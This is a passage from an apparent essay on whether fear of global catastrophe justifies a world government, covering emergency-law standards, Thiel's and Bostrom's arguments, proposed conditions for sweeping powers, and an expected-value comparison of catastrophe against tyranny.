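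Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that lawmakers who concentrate on extreme cases tend to write bad rules. He suspects that the same is true of policy about the future. Almost any police power seems justified in Bostrom's story of the easily made nuclear bomb, but hardly any does in a story about a permanent dictatorship. Hanson doubts that people can weigh such unlikely scenarios against each other. He adds that existing institutions handle them badly, citing policymakers' response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale.

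Ordinary cases can also be a bad guide, since a town that built its sea wall for an average tide would eventually flood. Hanson's warning is a reason against giving an authority sweeping permanent powers because of one frightening story, but not against preparing for rare disasters. He suggests improving how governments work in general, so that people get more of the benefits of government and fewer of the harms. That would help whichever extreme scenario turned out to be real, though it may be too slow for an advocate of world government who thinks disaster is close.

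### What fear does to ordinary politics

Outside philosophy, the burden can shift simply because people are frightened and in a hurry. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the field that studies threats to human survival. They warn of "response risk", the danger that a response to a threat will itself do harm. They also describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a crisis with emergency powers that strengthen those already in charge.

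One of their examples is the Patriot Act, which allowed the United States government, among other things, to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. The country adopted it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critics had little time to gather evidence, and anyone who wanted to wait for it could seem to be risking another attack. Cremer and Kemp also describe how fear of nuclear war led Americans to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes. Cremer and Kemp think human extinction would be an even better excuse for such powers.

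Each example concerns a single country, and the nuclear one has an explanation besides fear, since missiles can arrive too quickly for a parliament to meet. But the examples show how a danger can lead people to accept powers they would otherwise have debated for years. Cremer and Kemp show only that writing about human extinction could have this effect, not that it has.

They treat Bostrom less carefully. They write that he "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance" and call this his "preferred solution". Some readers rightly objected that this mistakes analysis for advocacy, the same objection that Tabarrok faced.

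Cremer and Kemp's criticism of how Bostrom presented his ideas is stronger. His paper appeared in a policy journal, and the summary that Tabarrok quoted mentions none of the drawbacks of surveillance. In a 2021 article for the general public, he told readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes "might be the only way" to make civilisation safe. An ambitious ruler could quote either text and leave out the conditions. That is a reason to write more cautiously, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

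Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate such policies, and ordinary people to approve them before they take effect. Those who propose a drastic remedy would then bear the burden of persuading the people who would have to live with it. This would be difficult to do for the whole world. A reader also pointed out that future generations, who have a great deal at stake, cannot vote.

Critics may also face a heavy burden of proof. In *Democratising Risk*, a forum post about how colleagues received the paper, Cremer says that reviewers placed an "unbelievably high" burden of proof on its claims, yet the field adopted differential technological development, which Bostrom recommends, with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. This is one side's account, and a commenter blamed the hostile reception on the paper itself, saying it tried to cover too much and often asserted things without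 arguing for them. Both explanations could be partly true, and finding out would require comparing what reviewers asked of this paper with what they asked of papers they agreed with.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) draw on securitisation theory, which holds that calling something a threat to survival is a political act, because it can justify measures that normal politics would not allow. In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed treating humanity's survival as a matter of security in this sense. Hobson and Corry respond by distinguishing threats, which are direct and close, such as an army on the border, from risks, which are conditions that might one day lead to harm. Risks are everywhere, they argue, so emergency measures against them could spread to every part of life.

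Hobson and Corry also doubt that anybody can speak for humanity. People disagree about what is worth protecting, and a powerful group may present its own interests as everyone's. They fear that existential security could become the work of a "global security elite". At worst, they think, making security a goal for the whole planet "smuggles in" the idea of a global state. People who start by asking who will protect humanity may assume the answer is a single institution before anyone has shown that one is necessary.

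Hobson and Corry offer no case in which this has happened. They also allow that talk of existential security could lead to collective measures the world needs. A fire warning gives firefighters more power over other people's property, but the fire may still be real. Their argument does support asking, whenever someone declares an emergency on humanity's behalf, who would gain power from it.

### Thiel and the fear of Armageddon

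The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, goes further and argues that fear would bring about a world government. In an October interview for the Hoover Institution (2024), he discussed two early twentieth-century works of fiction, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the Antichrist, the biblical enemy of Christ, becomes ruler of the world, but neither author convincingly explains how. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplies the explanation, and that the Antichrist would take power by constantly talking about Armageddon and offering people "peace and safety".

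He compares two ways of putting the choice. The 1946 slogan "One world or none" suggests that a world government is the only alternative to destruction, so it seems that everybody should want one. "Antichrist or Armageddon" describes the same two outcomes but makes both sound terrible, which gives people a reason to look for a third.

Thiel developed these ideas in four lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, which Reason (2025) found surprisingly libertarian. According to *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic*, in the American religious journal *First Things*, he claims that people are using fears about human survival to bring about an "unjust peace". He has also written two essays for the journal with Sam Wolfe. The second, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (Thiel and Wolfe, 2026), refers to a "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the biblical apocalypse.

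Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel calls people such as the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. Thiel does not think they mean any harm, but he thinks they are unknowingly helping to build the treaties, shared regulations and AI moratoriums that a future world ruler would need.

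The argument can be made without the theology. A world government would be dangerous because nothing outside it could check its power and nobody could leave. Thiel compares it to "East Germany with no escape". People would not normally agree to such a government, but they might if they were frightened enough of something worse. Campaigners who spread that fear and build global institutions therefore make a world tyranny more likely, whatever they intend. The Cato Institute essay says, more mildly, that fear of global warming, pandemics and financial crises is making some influential people more sympathetic to world government, though it considers one highly unlikely any time soon.

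The atomic scientists' campaign of the late 1940s is a partial test of the claim about fear. It produced neither a world government nor international control of uranium, though people had just seen what atomic bombs could do. So fear of catastrophe is not enough to produce a world state, and it can have the opposite effect by making governments hold on to their weapons. Thiel could reply that a future threat might be more frightening, or that the fear has to last longer, but that is a different claim, and he would need evidence for it.

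Thiel also thinks that people should worry much more about a world state than about Armageddon, "because no one's worried about it". People have worried about a world state for centuries, and Bostrom and Caplan have both described how one could go wrong. Even if Thiel were right about the neglect, that would be a reason to study the danger more, not evidence that the danger is greater, since many unlikely things also worry few people.

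### How the burden can move the other way

Used carelessly, Thiel's argument shifts the burden of proof in the same way as the catastrophe arguments he criticises. If fear of catastrophe is how a tyrant would win power, anyone who warns of a catastrophe becomes a suspect, and anyone who proposes cooperation has to prove that it will not end in world tyranny. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* criticises him for this, saying that in his scheme whoever slows technology down is preparing the ground for the Antichrist. Lichtenberg likewise objects that the argument closes the debate, because nobody can discuss in good faith whether a carbon price is well designed if the people proposing it are the Antichrist's helpers.

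Thiel expects the Antichrist to look like a great humanitarian, so the accused cannot clear themselves by showing good intentions. But if harmless and dangerous proposals both look benevolent, then looking benevolent is not evidence either way. If one treaty in a hundred would lead to tyranny and all hundred sound kind and reasonable, then a treaty that sounds that way still has a one in a hundred chance of leading to tyranny. To estimate the risk more accurately, a critic has to look at the powers the treaty creates.

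Thiel also argues for accepting dangerous technology on the grounds that a society without economic growth would become nastier and more autocratic, because people could gain only at one another's expense. *EA as Antichrist* restates this in secular terms. Stagnation leads to conflict, and AI seems to be the only technology that can produce much growth soon, so people should accept more risk from new technologies in return for growth. This argument has the same form as a catastrophe argument, with stagnation as the threat and faster technology as the remedy. Its defenders therefore have to support each step too, including the claim about AI. They also have to show that regulation would stop growth, not just slow or redirect it.

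Critics often mention Thiel's business interests. Lichtenberg notes that Palantir depends on light regulation of surveillance, that Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI companies, and that his Antichrist resembles "everyone who would constrain his portfolio". These interests are a good reason to check his factual claims and to ask which dangers he leaves out. It is also odd that someone who fears a state that monitors "every keystroke everywhere" co-founded a surveillance company. But none of this shows that a world government would be safe or that fear could not bring one about, and the argument would be just as good or bad if someone with no investments made it.

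### From treaty to world government

The argument also depends on treating very different arrangements as the same. In the 2024 interview, Thiel's host quoted Bostrom's call for "effective global governance". Thiel later summarised Bostrom's solution as "effective world government", with police who would also stop people from holding too diverse a set of views. Bostrom mentions diverse motives as one cause of the danger, but he does not propose to police opinions.

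Replacing "governance" with "government" is more understandable, since a world government is one way to get the powers Bostrom describes. But as Cremer and Kemp report, his term also covers a very robust system of cooperation between states. The change matters much more when the proposal is an ordinary treaty. A treaty usually covers one subject, and most treaties let members leave. The Paris Agreement, which Lichtenberg names as one of Thiel's targets, lets each country set its own emissions goal, and the United States has withdrawn from it twice.

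A critic can reply that treaties are dangerous because they can lead to a world government. Suppose that this would take five steps: an inspectorate, a power to punish states, an army, a general power to tax, and the end of the right to leave. If each step had a 30 per cent chance of following from the one before, a treaty would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to a world government. If each had an 80 per cent chance, the figure would be 33 per cent. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how easily the steps follow from one another. They don't always follow, since the Montreal Protocol has been in force since 1989 and has not led to the creation of an army.

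In the same interview, Thiel accepted that countries should perhaps have trade treaties, but said that people who do not believe in free trade should negotiate them, because they will pay attention to the details. This advice is sensible and would work just as well for treaties on weapons or the climate. A sceptical negotiator rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want each new power, without treating every agreement as a step towards tyranny.

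Some advocates of world government make the opposite leap. They show that states need common rules on matters such as carbon emissions, and conclude that states need a common government. Tännsjö, for example, argues from the failure of climate negotiations to a world authority from which no state may secede.

Two public appeals from 2025 show how far the label fits current proposals about AI. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October, calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly surpass human abilities, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not call for a world government or any new international body. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and to back the agreement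 with strong enforcement, which amounts to a treaty between states.

So neither appeal is a proposal for world government. But a critic can still fairly ask who would enforce a ban against a powerful country that rejected it, and the statement on superintelligence contains no answer. Trade restrictions or inspections by other states would be a lesser measure than world government, but Thiel's description would be much closer to the truth if the statement's supporters proposed an authority that could force its way into any laboratory in any country.

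## What each side must show before the costs are weighed

A large enough threat can seem to justify almost any remedy, including one that nobody has worked out. Suppose a campaigner proposes a Council of Guardians with unlimited powers and gives it a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity from extinction. Using Huemer's figure of 100 trillion future lives, the council would save 100,000 lives on average, so it would seem worth founding even if 50,000 people died in the process. A rival could make the same case for a council with the opposite policies by giving it the same chance.

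The campaigner's probability is made up, but nobody could replace it with a better one until the campaigner explained what the council would do, because an inspectorate and an army prevent different things and endanger different people. So a proposal has to meet some conditions before its benefits and harms can be weighed. Other conditions guard against bias, because the people who propose a new power often hope to hold it, and they usually also supply the estimates.

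### Rules for ordinary emergencies

The political scientist Rita Floyd asks in *The Morality of Security* (2019) whether a threat to survival "overrides all moral concerns". Lawyers have had to answer a narrower version of this question, because governments regularly claim that an emergency entitles them to do what the law normally forbids.

Article 4 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), the main treaty on the subject, allows a state to suspend some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must proclaim the emergency officially, may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and must tell the other parties to the treaty at once which rights it has suspended and why. It may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life, freedom of thought, and protection from torture and slavery.

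The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained these rules in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). A state must justify both the emergency and each measure it takes. Proving that a flood threatens the nation, for example, does not prove that the government needs to close newspapers. The measures must also be temporary, and the state's main aim must be a return to normal. The committee complains that some states have sent only brief notices of what they were doing, or none at all.

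The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) interpret the Covenant in more detail but are not a treaty. The Netherlands' permanent representative sent them to the United Nations in a note (1984). According to the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists, they were drafted because governments had often used emergencies as a pretext for repression.

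Under the Siracusa Principles, the state bears the burden of justification, and its own judgement is not conclusive. It may not take extraordinary measures if ordinary ones would be adequate. The procedure for declaring an emergency must exist beforehand, and the legislature must review the measures promptly and at regular intervals. Afterwards the state must restore every right in full and take steps to compensate people who suffered injustice. The danger must also be actual or imminent, so a state may not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

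Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, set a similar test for war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He held that a country may break the rule against attacking civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is imminent and unusually horrifying and nothing else will avert it. He thought Britain might have met this test when it stood almost alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike at Germany. But he thought the test did not excuse the bombing of German cities that Britain continued long after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, when most of the bombing's civilian victims were killed.

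Floyd's theory covers emergencies of every kind. By "securitisation" she means dealing with a threat through measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable. Her summary in *Symposium introduction* gives five criteria for starting:

1. There is an objective threat to the survival or essential character of something, and it is likely enough to materialise.
2. The thing under threat deserves protection. A political order deserves it only if it meets its own people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
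3. Those who act sincerely intend to protect it.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
5. The measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Under the fourth criterion, the only benefit that counts is protection from the threat itself. Someone who argues that the threat of nuclear war justifies a world government could not count its benefits to trade as well. The emergency measures must address only that threat, do as little harm as possible, respect certain human rights, and stop once the threat has gone.

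Floyd leaves out two traditional tests for a just war. She drops legitimate authority because she wants the theory to cover actors other than states, and last resort because she thinks people may take emergency measures as soon as the evidence suggests they are the best option. She brings last resort back in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her book *The Duty to Secure* (2024), where she argues that emergency measures become a duty only after someone has tried less harmful options at least once and they have failed. Trying them gives better evidence than predicting their results, and it may also reduce the threat. If nobody has tried the treaties, this requirement is a problem for anyone who says that the world *must* have a world government because treaties would fail.

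These standards are hard to meet. Ian Loader, a criminologist who took part in the same symposium, quotes Floyd's admission that there may be no real example of an emergency that satisfies her criteria. All these writers are considering someone who already holds power and wants more of it temporarily. A world government would be new and permanent, so its advocates should have to meet standards at least as strict.

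### Eight conditions

Put together, these sources suggest eight conditions for a proposal to create sweeping powers against a catastrophe.

1. It names a specific threat and offers evidence that others can check.
2. It describes a specific institution, including who commands it and whom it can coerce.
3. It explains step by step how the institution would remove the threat or greatly reduce it.
4. No lesser measure would be adequate.
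5. There is a credible route from the present world to the institution.
6. The institution has only the powers it needs against the threat.
7. Somebody outside the institution can hold its rulers to account.
8. There is a way to end it or take its powers back.

The conditions on the threat, lesser measures, limited powers and ending closely follow both the law and Floyd's theory. The condition requiring a causal account extends her criterion that measures should have a good chance of success. The accountability condition comes from the law, which relies on legislatures and courts. The other two conditions, a specific institution and a credible route, are additions. Emergency law hardly needs them, because the state seeking the powers already exists. The list has no legal force, and someone else could reasonably combine the same sources differently.

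The list also leaves out the requirement that the danger be imminent. That requirement makes sense for a riot or an invasion, where a government that cannot point to an immediate danger probably has weak evidence or time to try something milder. But a plague that kills billions from one release might become imminent only when it was too late to prepare. The proposer should instead have to show directly that the evidence is good and that lesser measures would not do, which includes showing that waiting would leave too little time.

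The last condition also needs care, because some threats never end, and an expiry date tied to the end of such a threat would be useless. It would be better for the powers to lapse every ten years unless the members' own parliaments renewed them. The members would also have to remain able to govern themselves, or they would have no real choice but to renew.

A proposal can meet the conditions and still be a bad one. Suppose the threat is 60 per cent likely to be real, the founders are 60 per cent likely to succeed in creating the institution, and the institution, once created, is 60 per cent likely to work. If these chances are independent, the probability that the threat is real and the plan removes it is only about 22 per cent. Each part may be credible enough to deserve a hearing, but the low combined probability still matters when people weigh the benefits against the costs.

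### Consent and democracy

A government can be answerable to people who never agreed to have it. Article 1 of the Covenant gives all peoples the right to "freely determine their political status", which suggests that a world government would need their consent.

According to Tanyi, the philosopher Sam Director doubts that consent can justify a world government. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to in suitable circumstances, whether or not anyone asks them. Director argues that theories based on it do not fit the complexity and diversity of the whole world. He thinks actual consent avoids this problem but would produce a highly unstable government.

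Actual consent would be fragile. If each of the United Nations' 193 members had a 99 per cent chance of renewing its consent in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would renew would be about 14 per cent. A few departures would hardly weaken a defence against asteroids, but the absence of a single country might be enough to allow an engineered plague to spread.

A threat of extinction may not be enough to establish hypothetical consent to a particular world government. Almost anyone would rather live under a world government than die, but people who would all accept *some* world government might still reject the one on offer. One vote per person would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, while one vote per state would give Tuvalu as many votes as India. Frank Abumere, writing in the same journal issue as Director, is more hopeful.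 He rejects the idea that a government becomes less legitimate as it grows, and thinks its legitimacy depends on the social contract that produces it and how well it keeps that contract. On his view, too, nobody can judge a world government's legitimacy without knowing its terms.

Another response is to argue for less democracy. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, start from Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or which generation they belonged to, and he thinks they would insist on an equal right to vote and hold office. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also care greatly about existential risk, since they might belong to a generation endangered by earlier carelessness.

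Porter and Gibbons argue that democracies may handle the risk of global catastrophe badly because most voters know little about politics, have little reason to think about it carefully, and reward politicians for quick results. They compare the choice of whether to require democracy to betting on a series of horse races after seeing one colt limp past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be no better, but there is reason to doubt that this one will win every race. They conclude that people choosing principles of justice have reason not to make democracy a requirement. Societies could then experiment with other systems, such as choosing legislators by lot or giving more influence to well-informed voters.

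Existing democracies are richer than existing dictatorships and suffer fewer famines. Porter and Gibbons answer that liberal institutions, rather than voting, may explain this, and that untried systems might do better than either democracy or dictatorship.

This argument offers little support for a world despotism, and Porter and Gibbons do not discuss world government. They claim only that there is a significant reason against requiring democracy, and that other reasons might outweigh it. They would allow only systems that protect all the other basic liberties, and they count permanent worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe. Their experiments also require different societies to try different systems and compare the results. A loose federation could allow that, but a centralised world government would make it much harder.

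### Dividing the burden

The Siracusa Principles place the whole burden of proof on the state. That is fair when a government wants to detain someone, since the government has the power and most of the evidence. In the debate over world government, each side defends an arrangement that could end in disaster, so dividing the burden is fairer.

| Condition | Who speaks first, and what they must show | Evidence that is enough to require a reply | What the other side must then do |
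|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Proposer: what could happen, how, and roughly how likely it is | Data or models that experts from rival countries can check | Find a fault in the evidence, or accept the threat and explain how else to meet it |
| Institution | Proposer: who commands it, with what forces, and over whom | A draft charter | Identify a power that is missing or unnecessary |
| Causal account | Proposer: each step from an order to a smaller danger, including what happens if a state refuses | The record of similar bodies, or realistic exercises | Say which step would fail, and why |
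| Lesser measures | Proposer for measures already in use; critic for any new one | A fair trial of the measure, or a gap it clearly could not close | Proposer: explain why the critic's alternative leaves too much danger |
| Route | Proposer: how states would join, and what happens if a nuclear power will not | Commitments from the states whose refusal would matter most | Say who would refuse, and what would follow |
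| Limits | Proposer: why the institution needs each power | A closed list of powers, and a court that can enforce it | Show how a power on the list could grow |
| Accountability | Proposer: who can remove the rulers, and how | A body that the rulers neither appoint nor command | Explain how a faction could get round it |
| Ending | Proposer: who can take the powers back, and when | Powers that lapse unless others renew them | Show who could block the process |

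Those who propose a world government have more to show, because they want to change everyone's government. But critics who accept that the threat is serious must also explain how the world would otherwise meet it. They may answer that nothing would remove the threat completely and that living with the remaining risk is better than living under a world government, as long as they say roughly how large that risk is. It is not enough for them to reject treaties as useless and world government as intolerable.

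Critics who predict tyranny must explain how it would come about. "Power corrupts" is too vague, since it applies equally to governments that are not tyrannies, such as Denmark's. Caplan does better, because he explains why it would be so hard to remove a faction that had seized a world government. An advocate can respond to that, for example by proposing that members keep control of their armed forces.

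Suppose a minister wants a world authority to run every laboratory that handles dangerous germs. If proposers carry the whole burden of proof, a critic can defeat the plan by asking for proof that no tyrant will ever capture the authority. Nobody could prove that, so the laboratories stay as they are, however dangerous they may be. If critics carry the whole burden, the minister wins because nobody can prove that the laboratories are safe. But a general who wants the strongest army to run them would win for the same reason, and the world cannot adopt both plans.

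When the burden of proof is divided, the minister begins with evidence that an accident could kill millions. The critic accepts it and proposes that each country license its own laboratories. The minister replies that one country has refused to license any. The critic suggests banning exports of equipment to that country, and the minister then has to explain why a ban would not be enough. They may never agree, but they now know that they disagree about whether a ban would be enough, and evidence on export bans could help settle that.

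### The High-tech Panopticon

The High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a recording device, is a useful test of the conditions because Bostrom describes it so fully.

The threat is the weakest part of the argument. Bostrom describes a type of invention that would let a few people destroy civilisation, but gives no evidence that any particular invention of this type is coming. This also weakens the causal account, because nobody can say whether officers would recognise preparations to use an invention that does not exist.

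The system would also have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose that 8,000 people, or one in a million, try to destroy civilisation in the same year. If the system detects 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it flags about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter, and still misses eight plotters. In the worst case, any one of those eight could kill billions.

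Officials would also use the recordings for much more than preventing catastrophe. Bostrom counts it as an advantage that such a system could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and save money on police and prisons, which would be welcome in a decent society.

Bostrom has thought harder about accountability. Computers and human supervisors would watch the officers who watch everyone else. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which the system would need permission from several independent parties to operate, and each official would see only the information they needed. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. He is not reassuring about ending the system, since he quotes a writer who warns that such an "architecture of surveillance" would be hard to dismantle.

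So a proposal to build the Panopticon today would fail the conditions on the threat, the causal account and the limits on its powers, and might also fail several others. A much smaller system could do better, such as cameras in the few laboratories that work with a known germ. It would address a specific danger, and inspectors would know what to look for.

### Tännsjö's Security Council

Tännsjö's plan for members of the UN Security Council to seize power responds to climate change, a much better documented threat because anybody can examine the evidence. He also names the institution and its main tasks. But he doesn't explain well how it would make powerful states obey, and he holds lesser measures to a stricter standard than his own plan.

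The plan is weakest on accountability and on ensuring that the conspirators' rule would end. They would disobey the governments that appointed them, and no court or parliament could remove them. Nothing would oblige them to hold the elections Tännsjö expects, and no country could leave in the meantime. A coup also cannot meet the Siracusa Principles' requirement that emergency procedures exist in advance.

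Floyd's later work gives him little help. In *The Duty to Secure*, she suggests that the UN Charter amounts to a social contract between the world's people and the Security Council. This contract gives the Council an overriding duty to take emergency measures if the conditions are met and there is no other protector. She wants the duty to cover threats that nobody intends, which would presumably include climate change. But if the duty comes from the Charter, the Council's members can hardly appeal to it while overthrowing the Charter's system of sovereign states and vetoes.

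### An inspectorate for one class of weapon

An inspectorate that controls only nuclear weapons comes much closer to meeting the conditions. The threat already exists, and the weapons' destructive power is well established. The inspectorate's task is clear, and inspectors know how to look for the large sites that enrich uranium. Such an inspectorate is itself a lesser measure than world government.

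The limits on a world government depend on its charter. Bostrom imagines an authority that orders every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspects states with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary". That phrase could allow searches of every home in the world. A better charter would list the kinds of site that inspectors may enter, state the evidence they need before entering anywhere else, and name the court that settles disputes.

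Chemical weapons already have such an agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2023 it confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Relying on declarations is a weakness, however. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but international investigators found that its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. States would probably be less willing to give up nuclear weapons than chemical ones, because nuclear weapons matter more to their survival.

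The hardest condition for a nuclear inspectorate to meet is showing how it could be established. All nine nuclear states would have to agree, and the Baruch Plan failed when there was only one. The right to leave is also a problem, since it makes the agency easy to end but also lets states escape inspection. Bostrom mentions that the global authority could keep some nuclear weapons to deter cheating. That might solve the enforcement problem, but an agency with the world's only nuclear weapons could threaten every country, so it would need safeguards as strong as those of a world government.

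### When evidence is secret or time is short

Meeting the first condition can be dangerous when the evidence needs to stay secret. If a laboratory found an easy way to make a deadly plague, publishing the evidence would also teach others how to make it.

The condition requires evidence that others can check, but the evidence need not be public. A government could show it to a small panel of scientists from rival countries, including known sceptics. The panel would announce only whether the danger was real and what kind of controls would reduce it. This would carry some risk of a leak, but so would any attempt to found a world government based on secret evidence, because officials in nearly two hundred states would want to know the reason.

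Having insiders check one another's work is a weaker safeguard. Bostrom describes a report that Robert Oppenheimer commissioned on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In 1946, after the United States had already exploded several bombs, the report concluded that this was unreasonable to expect but called further work "highly desirable".

Secrecy can also protect the people in charge. When the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, its writer Howard Morland argued that letting a few "experts" put subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. Publishing the secrets was reckless, but his worry is sound. Evidence that only a few people have seen should therefore justify less power, for less time, than public evidence would. It might be enough to close a laboratory for six months while a panel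 investigates, but not to found a permanent government.

When a threat is urgent, there may be no time to test lesser measures. Floyd allows for this in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*. A government whose country is under missile attack must try to shoot the missiles down if it can, without attempting diplomacy first, because it already has enough evidence that diplomacy would come too late.

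Nobody could found a world government while missiles were in the air. Bostrom's answer to short warnings is to build what is needed in advance. That leaves years to draft a charter, test the alternatives and let critics examine the evidence, so a proposal must still meet the conditions even if the eventual warning would be short. Short warnings are a better reason for existing governments to agree beforehand on emergency steps that expire quickly, such as a 30-day halt to sales of certain laboratory equipment.

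### The danger of acting too late

Strict conditions could still cause fatal delay, especially if critics keep asking for more evidence. Dividing the burden of proof limits this tactic, because a critic who accepts the threat must propose an alternative, and both sides can agree in advance on how to judge it. Suppose they agree to try national licensing of DNA companies for five years, then have investigators place fake orders for dangerous sequences. The scheme passes if companies fill fewer than one in a thousand. If companies fill one in twenty, critics cannot simply ask for another five years.

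Governments can take smaller steps without meeting these conditions. Vaccines, air filters and better disease monitoring do not place anyone under a new authority, so governments can adopt them on much weaker evidence. A treaty that countries can leave needs more justification than these measures, but less than a world government they cannot leave.

Even so, insisting on the conditions could be a terrible mistake. There may be a threat that only a world government could stop, and only if people founded it early, on weak evidence. But a rule that allowed them to do so would also allow other plans backed by equally weak evidence, such as Russell's plan to threaten the Soviet Union with war.

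## Weighing the threat against the remedy

Once a proposal has met these conditions, people have to compare the danger a world government would remove with the danger it would create.

### A formula for the comparison

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe over some period, such as the next century, if states carry on as they are. A world government would remove a share *r* of that chance, and the best lesser measure would remove a share *m*. If the loss from the catastrophe is *L*, a world government prevents a loss of *prL* on average, of which the lesser measure would have prevented *pmL* anyway. Against this, let *q* be the chance that the world government becomes a lasting tyranny, and *T* the loss if it does. The net gain is

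*p*(*r* − *m*)*L* − *qT*.

The formula leaves out every other drawback, including the expense and the loss of national independence. That favours the proposal, so one that fails on these terms would do even worse if those drawbacks were counted. The formula also leaves out benefits unrelated to catastrophe, such as lower military spending.

So far the formula assumes that the world government already exists. An attempt to found one may fail, for instance because a nuclear power refuses to join, and it may start a war. If the attempt succeeds with chance *s*, and adds a chance *k* of catastrophe whether it succeeds or not, its value is

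*s*[*p*(*r* − *m*)*L* − *qT*] − *kL*.

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. *L* is 1 and *T* is 0.6, so a lasting tyranny is three-fifths as bad as the catastrophe. The value of *r* is 0.8. In the last column, the attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and adds a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Share a lesser measure removes (*m*) | Chance of tyranny (*q*) | Net gain from a world government | Value of an attempt |
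|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 5% | 0.05 | −0.005 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 0 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 25% | −0.12 | −0.056 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 25% | 0.27 | 0.061 |

In the top row, no lesser measure works. The world government removes 80 per cent of a 10 per cent danger, a benefit of 0.08, and the risk of tyranny subtracts 0.03, leaving a gain of 0.05. If a treaty could halve the danger, the world government's benefit beyond the treaty's would be only 0.03, and the risk of tyranny would cancel it exactly.

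The 25 per cent figure for tyranny is Caplan's guess for a world with only one country, and it covers a thousand years. Anyone who uses it should estimate the chance of catastrophe over the same period, because using the chance for a single century would bias the comparison against world government.

### Which numbers decide the answer

The danger is the same in the first three rows, yet the gain falls from 0.05 to −0.12. Two people can therefore agree completely about the threat but disagree about world government because one trusts treaties more or fears tyranny less.

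How much the threat matters depends on how well the lesser measures work. Raising *p* by ten percentage points adds 0.08 to the gain if no lesser measure works, but only 0.03 if one removes half the danger. If a treaty would work as well as a world government, raising *p* adds nothing.

The top row also shows that a world government can be worth having but not worth trying to found. With a gain of 0.05 and a 30 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it adds 2 per cent, it needs a 40 per cent chance of success to break even. In the bottom row, where the danger is grave and lesser measures barely help, a chance of success of about 7.5 per cent would be enough to offset the same added risk.

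The inputs also affect one another. Suppose the founders give the government a larger army, which raises *r* from 0.8 to 0.9. If the danger is 10 per cent, this adds 0.01 to the expected benefit. But if the larger army also raises the chance of tyranny by two percentage points, it adds 0.012 to the expected harm, so the government would be better without the larger army.

### Counting future generations

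Many advocates would say these numbers greatly understate the catastrophe, because human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. On Huemer's figures, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 trillion future lives is equivalent to 100 million deaths, which makes an objection about money seem trivial.

However, a permanent tyranny would harm those future people too. If it took away 60 per cent of the value of every future life, *T* would still be 0.6 times *L*. Both sides of the formula would grow in the same proportion, so no gain or loss in the table would change sign.

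The answer does change if only one of the two disasters lasts. Suppose the threat is extinction, humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, and the tyranny would collapse after a thousand. The tyranny would then affect only about one future person in a thousand, and *T* would fall to 0.0006 of *L*. The third row of the table would change from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of nearly 0.03, even with a 25 per cent chance of tyranny.

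Suppose instead that the threat is a war that would kill 1.2 billion people, after which the survivors would recover fully, and that the tyranny would last for the whole million years. If the chance of war is 10 per cent and a world government would cut it by 3 percentage points more than a treaty would, the world government would save 36 million more lives on average. But even a one-in-a-million chance of such a tyranny would be as bad as losing 60 million lives, so the world government is the worse choice by Huemer's way of counting. Advocates of world government who fear a catastrophe that humanity would survive should therefore be wary of appealing to distant generations.

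### Why protection has to last

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad questions whether reducing the risk of extinction is as valuable as such arguments suggest, even if future people count as much as present ones. His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value, *v*, and each century the same risk of extinction, *x*. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *x* of surviving this century, (1 − *x*)² of surviving two, and so on. Adding up the value of all these centuries, each multiplied by the chance of surviving it, gives

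*v*(1 − *x*)/*x*.

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only 4*v*, as much as four centuries of human life. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999*v*.

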